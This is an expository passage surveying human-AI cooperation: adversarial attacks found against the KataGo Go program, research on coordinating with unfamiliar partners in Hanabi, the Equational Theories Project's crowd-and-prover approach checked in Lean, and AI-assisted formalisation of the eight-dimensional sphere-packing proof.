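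The repairs made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games using less than 5% of the computing power spent on training its target, but it did worse when KataGo searched more. Attackers also had the easier task, because they could train for any length of time against an opponent that had stopped learning. Wang and colleagues think that with far more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical. The versions up to May 2024 had not reached that point.

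### Who can find such errors

Under the gain identity, a weaker partner could correct KataGo's errors with rings, because a person can recognise this type of position before the damage is done. Even novices can easily learn the defence, according to Tseng and colleagues. In ordinary games, a partner who watched for rings would have almost nothing to do, since opponents rarely build them. But against an opponent who knows the trick, a single override at the right moment could save most games. Researchers could measure this by pairing KataGo with a novice who has learned the defence and having them play against the attacker.

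The error was far easier to recognise than to discover. Professionals and enthusiasts had trained with KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either of the weaknesses they found. KataGo was very strong on average but still made a blunder that a novice can learn to avoid, and it took another machine to find it. Once people had seen the attack, they worked out why it succeeded, turned it into a plan that anyone could follow, and came up with new ring positions that Wu added to KataGo's training.

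Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go also suits this way of finding errors, because every game has a clear winner and the attacker could play as many games as it needed against a frozen copy of its opponent. A machine would have more trouble finding a similar weakness where each attempt takes substantial resources or the winner is uncertain.

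## Hanabi: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

The chess programs built for weaker partners had to predict their partner's next move. In Hanabi, a program also has to interpret its partner's moves and choose moves that the partner will interpret correctly.

Players see every hand but their own, and together they build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each holds five cards from a deck of 50. Every colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand and uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. Playing a card that doesn't fit on any stack is a mistake, and the third mistake ends the game. The team's score is the number of cards it has stacked, up to 25. Some researchers let a team keep its points after a third mistake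 and others score the game as 0, so averages from different studies are not always comparable.

### One hint, two meanings

Suppose the green stack has reached 2, and Ben tells Ana that her newest card is her only green one. If Ana can see no other green cards in Ben's hand or among the discards, hers could be any of eight: two 1s, a 2, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Only a 3 is playable, so the hint alone gives her a 25% chance of playing the card successfully. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when a card is playable, the card must be a 3, and she should play it. But if they use colour hints to protect valuable cards, it is probably the 5. Playing it now would count as a mistake and discard the deck's only green 5, which would limit their score to 24.

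*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the literal content of a hint grounded information. Anything else Ana infers from the hint depends on a convention. Conventions can build on one another. For example, once both players expect a hinted card to be played, not playing it can signal that something else is more urgent.

### Why copies fail with strangers

Most programs that learn Hanabi use reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting their strategy to raise the score. In self-play, a program trains with a copy of itself. The copies develop conventions because a hint that also means "play this card" is more useful than one that means only "green". Any convention works as long as both copies use it, and chance events in training determine which one they settle on.

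Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. The versions differed only in their random starting points and the details of their networks. Each version averaged 23.97 points with a copy of itself, but pairs of different versions averaged 2.52. One version used a hint of a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another responded to the same hint by playing its second card. *The Hanabi Challenge*, the 2019 paper that proposed the game as a test for AI, had found the same problem, with teams of different learning programs scoring only slightly more than zero.

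### Other-play: training across the game's symmetries

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a small game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but two strangers who do this match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

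Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected score, *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play instead looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here Φ is the set of symmetries, the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ is drawn from it at random. Hanabi's five colours can swap names without changing the game, which gives 120 relabellings. In training, each copy of the agent sees the cards under its own random recolouring, so a card that is green for one may be blue for the other. A code such as "green means discard your first card" then fails, because the partner may see the hint as blue. The hint still conveys its literal information, because it picks out the same cards.

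The table shows average scores for SAD with and without other-play. The prediction task, an addition designed for Hanabi, trains the program to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | With a copy | With another version |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
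| SAD, prediction task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowers an agent's score when it plays with a copy of itself, and it helps a great deal when the agent plays with other versions, though the prediction task alone helped slightly more. Other-play cannot remove a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one version trained with other-play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card".

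Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the problem is general. When several incompatible strategies score equally well on the other-play objective, other-play does not consistently pick the same one. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the mathematical problem, but only if everyone adopts the same arbitrary rule in advance. Strangers cannot do that, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem does not capture the one researchers wanted to solve.

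Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a program trained by self-play. Teams kept their points even if they made a third mistake. Teams with the other-play program averaged 15.75 points and made three mistakes in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games for teams with the self-play program. When two people played the same deck, one with each program, the other-play program scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three. Still, it averaged about eight points less with people than with a copy of itself. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself trained from different random starts, so a program's score with similar programs is a poor guide to its score with people.

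### Off-belief learning: starting from the literal hint

Off-belief learning removes conventions by changing how a program interprets the past. It starts from a strategy π₀ that picks moves at random, and learns a new strategy π₁. When the program works out which cards it might hold, it treats every earlier move as if π₀ had made it. A random player would name green whatever the number on the card, so Ben's hint tells Ana that the card is green and nothing else. When the program considers what will happen next, however, it expects both players to follow π₁. It therefore learns to give hints that a sensible partner can use. The value of a situation is

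$$V(s) = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid s, \pi_0)\; W(h)$$

where *s* is everything the player has seen so far and *h* is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. Pr(*h* | *s*, π₀) is the probability of that history if all past moves were random, and *W*(*h*) is the number of points the team can expect from then on if both players follow π₁.

Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves, this procedure has only one solution. Separately trained programs should therefore be compatible, apart from imperfections in training. The program averaged 20.92 points without conventions when playing with a copy of itself. Programs with conventions score about 24, which suggests that conventions are worth roughly three points per game.

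Repeating the procedure recovers most of those points. The level 2 program interprets past moves as if the level 1 program had made them. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, it infers that the partner can see a reason not to make it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that a level 4 program scored 24.17 points with a copy of itself and 23.93 with separately trained versions. It averaged 13.54 with programs built by other methods, some of them very weak.

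### Varied partners and human examples

Another remedy is to train with many partners. In fictitious co-play, researchers train a group of programs by self-play, save each one at several stages, and then train a new program to do well with all of the saved versions. The new program meets partners with different strengths and codes, but it may still fail with a code unlike any in the group. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained programs with partners that followed handwritten rules inspired by human play. Most of the programs played well only with the partners they had trained with, but training with one partner produced a much more general strategy.

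A program can also learn conventions from records of human games by predicting the next move. Pure imitation is fragile, because one odd move can lead to a position unlike any in the records, where the predictions are poor. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained imitators on 46,525 three-player games, and teams of these imitators made three mistakes in about 71% of their games. The researchers then trained them further by self-play while minimising

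$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^{\text{imitation}} \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

The first term rewards higher scores, and the second penalises differences between the new strategy π and the imitated one. The weight λ sets the balance between them. After this training, the share of games with three mistakes fell to 0.27%.

A program that imitates people can also serve as a training partner for a second program, which learns to play as well as possible with it. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested such a program, and another that combined imitation with search, in games with people of varying skill who did not know which players were machines. Both programs did better with these strangers than human experts did, though each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts kept a clear lead over the programs when paired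 with other experts, but there were few games in each group. Many advanced players also rarely play the two-player version, and they usually play with people they know. The result still shows that a program can be a good partner for strangers if it has learned how people play.

### Scores and opinions

A partner that helps a team score well may still be unpleasant to play with. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play program and three with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules based on human conventions. Half started with each program, and none knew which one they were playing with.

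The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt they understood it better and considered it the better player. Three people scored 24 in at least one game with the other-play program. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. One participant complained of giving the other-play program information that it "just throws away". Others said that playing with it took little mental effort because they had given up trying to work together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that people "consistently hated" playing with it.

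With so few participants, the programs could differ in quality even though the study found no significant difference. The preference also came mainly from experienced players, who made up two-thirds of the sample, while novices rated the two programs about the same. Experts normally agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards, whereas other-play is designed for a partner who was also trained to play with strangers.

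The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues tested eight programs with 241 participants, most of them less experienced. Each person played four games with each of two programs and then rated them for teamwork. SmartBot and other-play received similar ratings this time, which fits the earlier result for novices. The off-belief programs were among the highest rated, so a learned program can be a popular partner.

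The team's score was weakly related to the ratings. The correlation was 0.35. Excluding a program that moved at random lowered it to 0.20, so score then accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Participants reacted strongly to visible blunders. They could press a button to mark a questionable move. Of the presses made after the program had played a card, 43% were for cards that it already had enough information to identify as unplayable.

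Siu and colleagues conclude that some measures that don't involve human players, such as the variety of a program's moves, predict ratings better than the team's score does. That claim is less secure because each program has only one value on these measures, so the comparison depends on just eight programs, regardless of how many people took part. Those programs also differ in many other ways.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) added a human partner for comparison, which both of these experiments lacked. In the study, 94 people played two games each with another person, a rule-based program and a learned one. The researchers used these games and two other studies to develop questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems.

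### Where scores stand

Tests with people are slow, so Dizdarević and colleagues built stand-ins for human players, as other researchers had done with Maia in chess. They trained them on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, using imitation followed by self-play with the penalty described above. Anyone can enter a program in their challenge. It plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants may learn from only 3,079 human games, and a third mistake reduces the score to 0. These are the average scores published with the challenge in 2025:

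| Program | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained as a partner for an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play with penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
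| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Partner for an imitator, all human games* | *22.59* | *18.80* |
| *Stand-ins with each other* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

The best two-player entry used no human games. But a program trained to play with a model that imitated the full set of human games scored 22.59, almost as much as the stand-ins scored with each other. Knowing the partner's conventions in detail is therefore the most effective remedy where enough records exist.

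Hanabi has no human-alone baseline, so the natural comparisons are two people and two copies of the program. The level 4 off-belief program scores about 24.2 with a copy of itself, and the stand-ins for people score 22.8 with each other. A mixed pair scores 21.0, lower than either, though it should score somewhere in between if only skill mattered. The loss comes from misunderstanding, and improving the program's play with its own copies would not necessarily reduce it. A chess engine can make up for a partner who ignores its reasons, but a Hanabi program depends on its partner for every fact about its own cards.

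The stand-ins choose the same move as the human player only 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games, though several moves are often reasonable. They are based on play from one online community that shares a family of conventions, and the researchers have not yet tested them with people. Like Maia, they don't reproduce the way a person can lose patience with a partner.

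It is uncertain how well people ordinarily play Hanabi. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of people on hanab.live, while the two-player games released with *The Hanabi Challenge* average 23.4. *The Hanabi Challenge* reports that players often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach, so averages depend heavily on which games a researcher counts. None of the released games scored below 13, which suggests that the dataset leaves out failed games.

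DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played without any training for Hanabi. Giving it a description of the human conventions nearly doubled its average score in two-player games, but its median score remained 0, so at least half of those games ended in a third mistake. It played only 100 games in each setting, and its narrow lead with three players could be due to chance. Newer models may do much better. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models in games with two to five players and found that training a small open model on Hanabi data made it play as well as strong commercial reasoning models. This comparison measures how well the models play, and people may still find their moves hard to interpret.

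Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, can test whether these findings hold when timing matters. Two cooks move around a shared kitchen at the same time and try to deliver as many meals as possible before time runs out. The basic problem appears there too. According to Siu and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that programs which cooperate well with other programs can fail with people. The remedies carry over less well. Siu and colleagues report that fictitious co-play worked with people in Overcooked, but it scored only 14.01 with the stand-ins in Hanabi, and people gave low ratings to a Hanabi program trained in a similar way. One plausible reason is that a cook can see a partner's mistake and step around it, whereas a misread hint in Hanabi can waste a card that the team cannot replace. Because the games differ in both timing and visibility, an Overcooked kitchen in which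 each cook sees only half the room would help to separate their effects.

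## The Equational Theories Project: volunteers, automated provers and a proof checker

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao opened a research problem to anyone who wanted to join and let them use whatever software they liked. He relied on Lean's kernel, which checks every step of a proof, so contributors largely avoid the misunderstandings that can arise between Hanabi partners.

### Twenty-two million questions

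A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that turns any ordered pair of elements into an element of the same set. The whole numbers with addition form a magma, and so does any set with a completed table of results for ◇. An equational law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Law A implies law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B.

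*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. The project set out to decide, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

Weber and Tsyrklevich (2025), in *Equational Theories Project*, give a simple pair. The law x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because y can be any element, including x itself. The reverse is false, and a table with two elements proves it:

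| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Here 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1, so x = x ◇ x holds. But x = x ◇ y fails, because it would require 0 ◇ 1 to be 0, and 0 ◇ 1 is 1.

Other implications need a trick. For example, the law x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ y) implies x = x ◇ (x ◇ x). Let z be x ◇ x, and let y be (z ◇ z) ◇ w for any element w. The part after the first ◇ is then z ◇ ((z ◇ z) ◇ w), which equals z by the same law. That leaves x = x ◇ z, which is the target. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, finds this proof by assuming that the target is false and making substitutions until it reaches a contradiction.

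Every true implication has a finite proof by substitution, though it may be very long. Refuting a false one requires finding a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second, and that magma may have to be infinite. No general method can settle all such questions.

### A task list open to strangers

Tao had long expected mathematics to move in this direction. Quanta Magazine's *computer-assisted proofs* describes a panel discussion where he predicted projects with hundreds of people, whose results computers might check, and was met with disbelief. In the earlier Polymath projects, large groups had collaborated through blogs and wikis, but moderators had to review and combine the contributions, which nobody could do for 22 million statements. Tao (2024) limited the pilot to implications between single laws to keep it simple.

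More than 50 people contributed, including some with no graduate training in mathematics and some mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant. An organiser posted each task on a public board, often after discussion in the project's chat forum. Volunteers claimed tasks by leaving a comment, and a script ensured that only one person could hold a task at a time. In an earlier project, Tao had kept the list of claimed tasks by hand. Volunteers submitted their Lean code to a shared repository, where automatic checks compiled it and ran it through further tools, including Carneiro's alternative checker. If the code passed and the reviewers were satisfied, a maintainer added it to the project.

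Contributors could also post results they had not yet written in Lean. The project's website, *equational theories*, lists these as "conjectured", whether they came from a person or a program, and lists results as "proven" only once Lean has verified them.

### What the checker covered

Results from automated provers needed a proof in Lean, just as people's results did. Provers such as Vampire are complicated and can contain bugs, so participants wrote scripts that translated each prover's output into a Lean proof, and wrong results failed the check. Several times, participants entered a condition incorrectly into Prover9, an older prover, and obtained false proofs of a statement that is still open. According to Bolan and colleagues, many of the informal proofs that people wrote also contained substantial errors.

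Lean could not check whether a definition was the right one, so maintainers had to review definitions by hand. To close known loopholes, they also banned a Lean command that relies on compiled code outside the kernel and used a separate tool to confirm that no proof had added an axiom.

The last step also took place outside Lean. Lean's kernel checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs derived the other 21.4 million answers from these. The derivations use simple logic, and Bolan and colleagues note that they could be done in Lean too. Until then, Lean's guarantee covers most of the 22 million answers only indirectly.

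### Who settled what

The project finished on 14 April 2025, 201 days after Tao announced it. 8,178,279 implications are true, including each law's implication of itself, and 13,855,357 are false.

| Method | What it settled | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all tables with up to four elements | 13,632,566 false implications | 165 hours of processor time |
| Automated provers, with a few proofs by hand | All true implications | Complete in Lean by day 9 |
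| Larger and infinite counterexamples | The other 222,791 false implications | Informally complete by day 57 |
| Writing the last refutations in Lean | No new answers | Complete by day 201 |

The search through small tables refuted 98.4% of the false implications. Bolan and colleagues report 96.3%, but that does not match their totals. There are about 4.3 billion such tables, but 524 of them were enough to refute all of these implications. A table that satisfies exactly *m* of the 4,694 laws refutes *m* × (4,694 − *m*) implications, so one that satisfies 1,000 laws refutes about 3.7 million. The same search is infeasible for tables with five elements, because there are about 70 million times as many.

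Many of the remaining answers followed logically from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so the last implication needs no separate proof. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C. Swapping the two sides of every ◇ in a pair of laws also turns an answer about that pair into an answer about another. As a result, only 0.13% of the true implications needed a direct proof.

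The number of separate problems is therefore far smaller than 22 million. A law such as x = y ◇ z holds only in a magma with a single element, because every x must equal the same thing. Such a magma satisfies every other law too, so a law of this kind implies all 4,694 laws. The project found 1,496 of them. These implications make up about 7.02 million, or 86%, of the true ones.

The number of direct proofs each program found is uncertain. In Majdoddin and Tao (2025), *how many explicitly true relations were proved automatically*, Ruhollah Majdoddin credits 1,775 to Vampire and 5,574 to MagmaEgg, a prover written for the project. That would leave more than 3,000 for people. Tao replied that such counts were unreliable because participants had since replaced the original set of proofs with a smaller one. He also recalled a large Vampire run that proved every true implication needing a direct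 proof. Bolan and colleagues write that people proved very few by hand.

### Where people's ideas mattered

People contributed most to the false implications that small tables could not refute. Often they thought of a family of magmas, and a computer then searched it. Consider whether

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

implies x = x ◇ x. Apart from the magma with one element, the smallest magma that satisfies this law has seven elements, so the search up to four finds nothing. Trying every table with 11 elements is impossible. But if we assume that x ◇ y has the form *a*x + *b*y, with arithmetic modulo 11, there are only 121 choices of *a* and *b*. One that works is x ◇ y = x + 7y. The right-hand side of the law becomes 56x + 99y, which equals x modulo 11, so the law holds. But x ◇ x is 8x, which differs from x unless x is 0.

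Some false implications are true in every finite magma, so their counterexamples have to be infinite. Participants built many of these one entry at a time. They filled an empty place in the operation table with a new element, added whatever the law then required, and repeated the process indefinitely. The hard part was finding rules that ensured no later step would contradict an earlier one. Weber and Tsyrklevich describe how Vampire tested whether a set of rules still held after each new entry. If the rules failed, a small table showed where, and the participants' program used that table to add another rule.

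About two dozen refutations each needed their own construction. The hardest took several months to find and formalise. Several people wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

Some of this effort made up for inexperience with the software. Participants could not get Mace4, a program that searches for finite magmas, to find a counterexample to one false implication, so they used theory to construct one with 232 elements, although the smallest has 15. They later learned to give Mace4 facts that follow from the law the magma has to satisfy. Without these facts, the program had not finished checking magmas with 11 elements after seven hours, but adding two of them cut the time to under a second and made it feasible to search magmas with 15 elements. People still had to know which facts to add, and some true facts made the search slower.

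### How far the provers get alone

Mikoláš Janota later tested the Vampire prover without this help. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025), he found that Vampire can prove every true implication and refute the vast majority of the false ones. In a discussion among Reinke, Janota and Tao (2025), he said that purely automated methods had left 1,030 implications unsolved.

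By this count the mixed team achieved synergy, since it answered 1,030 questions that the machine alone did not. These are only 0.005% of the total, but that percentage is a poor measure of the value of the human work because so many of the questions were easy. Lean rejected wrong proofs, so people could work on the 1,030 without replacing any of the provers' right answers with wrong ones.

The comparison is not quite fair to either side. Janota ran his experiments after the project had ended, when its participants had already identified the difficult problems. On the other hand, some of Vampire's refutations do not meet the project's standard of proof. Vampire can refute an implication by running out of new consequences without finding a proof, and Janota points out that there is no immediate way to turn this into a Lean proof.

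### What language models could do at the time

Language models played a small part. They helped to write the project's web tools and completed lines of Lean code. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law, and participants verified them, which settled every implication from that law. But on most of the hard problems, the models produced no useful ideas that participants had not already thought of. The conventional provers were much more effective, although some people had hoped at the start that language models would write many of the proofs.

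This finding applies to the models publicly available in late 2024 and early 2025. By March 2026, the leading AI systems could settle many of the project's questions, though at considerable expense, according to *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on Tao's blog, What's new.

At least one related problem was still too hard for newer AI. Participants had extended the project to ask which implications hold in all finite magmas, and they answered every question except one and its mirror image:

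Does x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) imply x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x?

In December 2025, Brox, Meiburg and Le Floch (2025) discussed attempts to solve it with Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. Meiburg reported that several people had tried without success. He had also given Aristotle the participants' partial results, but it did not make good use of them.

The project also tested a small neural network that predicts whether one law implies another without proving it. After training on 60% of the answers, it predicted about 99.7% of the rest correctly. Trained on only 0.1%, it was right 92.2% of the time, whereas answering "no" to everything would be right about 63% of the time. But an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 66,000 wrong answers across the whole set, far more than the number of hard problems. Such predictions could help choose what a prover should try next, but they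 can't replace the proofs.

### Why this problem suited a crowd

Tao and his colleagues chose the problem partly because it suited this way of working. Volunteers could prove or refute one implication without understanding the rest of the project. The questions ranged from trivial to very hard, so a method that failed on the hardest might still settle thousands of others. Everyone could also see how many questions remained. Most research in mathematics concerns a few difficult questions, and a half-finished idea about one of them is much harder for a stranger to take over than a single implication.

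The specification was also settled from the start. Each law can be stated in one line, as can the definition of "implies". By contrast, volunteers formalising the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture spent much of the first few days agreeing on how to express entropy in Lean. When a theorem depends on many layers of definitions, deciding whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem can take expert judgement.

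Even with these advantages, the project depended on a small group of maintainers who understood both the mathematics and the software. They set the tasks, reviewed code, repaired the automation and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues say they should have organised this group before the launch. With too few reviewers early on, the project made design mistakes that were hard to undo and duplicated a theory of one type of magma that was already in Lean's library.

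Fast automation may also have kept participants from discovering some interesting proofs, because provers settled some questions before anyone looked for such proofs. For one law, however, participants developed an elaborate theory to refute implications before finding finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They write that they would not have discovered the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

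### Later projects

Other groups have adopted the method. The project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses the same system for claiming tasks, and had more than 50 contributors by April 2026, according to de Moura's *Lean* (2026). He also reports that AI translated a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into over 200,000 lines of Lean in two weeks. When AI can write that much, volunteers are less necessary for routine translation. De Moura argues that people then need better tools for seeing what the AI has built.

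In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis started a competition that uses the project's answers. Contestants write a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes to help cheap language models decide whether one law implies another. Without help, these models are right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Early cheat sheets raised their accuracy to between 55% and 60%. The contestants summarise useful methods, and the model applies them. In the first stage, models answer only true or false, so the results cannot show whether a model has a valid reason for its answer. For the second stage, the organisers planned to require a proof or a counterexample as well.

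A much larger test of open checking came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. He presented them as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. There was no human-readable version. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day, after several independent checkers had accepted it. They ran the checkers on an exported copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

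Reviewers still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they found that Alpöge's statement matched the definition already in Lean's library, and dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error.

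Volunteers helped to find the proofs in the Equational Theories Project, but here they started once a complete proof existed, first to check it and then to make it understandable. In a guest post on What's new, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman describe efforts to simplify the code and extract an argument that people can follow. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

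## Translating known proofs into Lean with AI

Unlike the laws in the Equational Theories Project, most published theorems need many definitions in Lean before anyone can state them. Translating such a theorem and its known proof into Lean is called formalisation, and it used to take experts months or years. AI now does much of the proving, but people still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem.

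One of the best-documented cases is the sphere-packing problem, which asks how densely equal balls can fill a space without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, where the densest arrangement, the E₈ packing, fills π⁴/384 of the space (about 25%). She and four colleagues soon solved the 24-dimensional case, and she received a Fields Medal in 2022. In 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalise the eight-dimensional proof.

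### From definitions to a checked proof

The work starts with definitions. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, define a packing as a set of centres and a positive distance *r* such that no two centres are closer than *r*. The balls have radius *r*/2. The density of a packing is

$$\Delta = \limsup_{R\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\text{balls} \cap B(0,R))}{\mathrm{Vol}(B(0,R))}$$

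where *B*(0, *R*) is a large ball of radius *R* around the origin. The formula uses an upper limit because the share of the large ball that the packing fills may keep fluctuating as *R* grows. The sphere packing constant is the smallest number that no packing's density exceeds.

With these definitions in place, the main theorem is short:

`theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`

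A reader has to follow each name in the Lean statement back to its definition to know what the statement means. The statement does not include the number π⁴/384, so getting that value in Lean requires a further theorem that calculates the density of E₈.

People have usually written such statements by hand. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalising the statements, but not the proofs, of the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading journal. They had rated 207 papers by how hard the main result would be to state. They formalised none of the 74 in the two hardest groups, largely because mathlib lacks definitions from whole areas of modern mathematics.

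AI tools now draft statements as well. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements, many of them unsolved problems. Most of the recent contributors used AI, but people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a system that automates part of the review. After AI programs formalise the definitions and the theorem, four checks compare the Lean code with the original, two directly and two after translating the code back into ordinary language. If the versions don't match, the system revises the theorem or the definitions behind it.

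The next step is to write a blueprint, a plan that divides the proof into small lemmas and records which depend on which. Viazovska herself wrote the first one for sphere packing. A blueprint can depart from the published proof where another route is easier in Lean. The team replaced her proof of two inequalities with a more algebraic one by Seewoo Lee. They also had to settle details that a paper can leave open. Viazovska's argument integrates functions along paths in the complex plane, and on paper the exact path doesn't matter. The team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles.

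Contributors can then prove the lemmas in any order, marking the missing proofs with `sorry`. AI has made the most progress on proving lemmas. Browning and colleagues' 50 statements went onto a public leaderboard in August 2026, and by 2 October, 40 had accepted proofs. Entries from one system, Axiom Prover, covered all 40. This was not a controlled test, since entrants could use any amount of computing power and human help.

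Most first attempts fail. *FATE* (2025) examined proofs that two DeepSeek models got mathematically right but failed to write correctly in Lean. Almost every attempt misused Lean's syntax and types or cited library theorems that did not exist or did not apply. A model that can run Lean can read the error message and try again. On 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, Claude Opus 5 proved 39% in one attempt without Lean and 68% when it could use Lean over several rounds. Part of that gain may come from having more attempts.

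### Gauss finishes the sphere-packing proof

By early 2026 the sphere-packing team had about 20,000 lines of Lean. The central argument uses a bound that Cohn and Elkies published in 2003. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function *f* on *d*-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that *f*(*x*) ≤ 0 at every distance of 1 or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform $\hat f$ is never negative. Then no packing can be denser than

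$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)} \cdot \mathrm{Vol}\left(B_d(0,\tfrac12)\right)$$

Viazovska found a function for which this bound is exactly the density of E₈. The function combines one part that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged with another whose sign the transform reverses. The team had defined both parts in Lean but had not yet proved these two properties. The proof requires moving an integral to a new path that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined, and mathlib had no suitable theorem for this.

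According to the Sphere Packing Project's history, the start-up Math, Inc. contacted the team in autumn 2025, after its AI system, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the code, including an integral the team had struggled with for months. The company then went quiet. On 30 January 2026, its chief executive told Hariharan that a new version of Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof.

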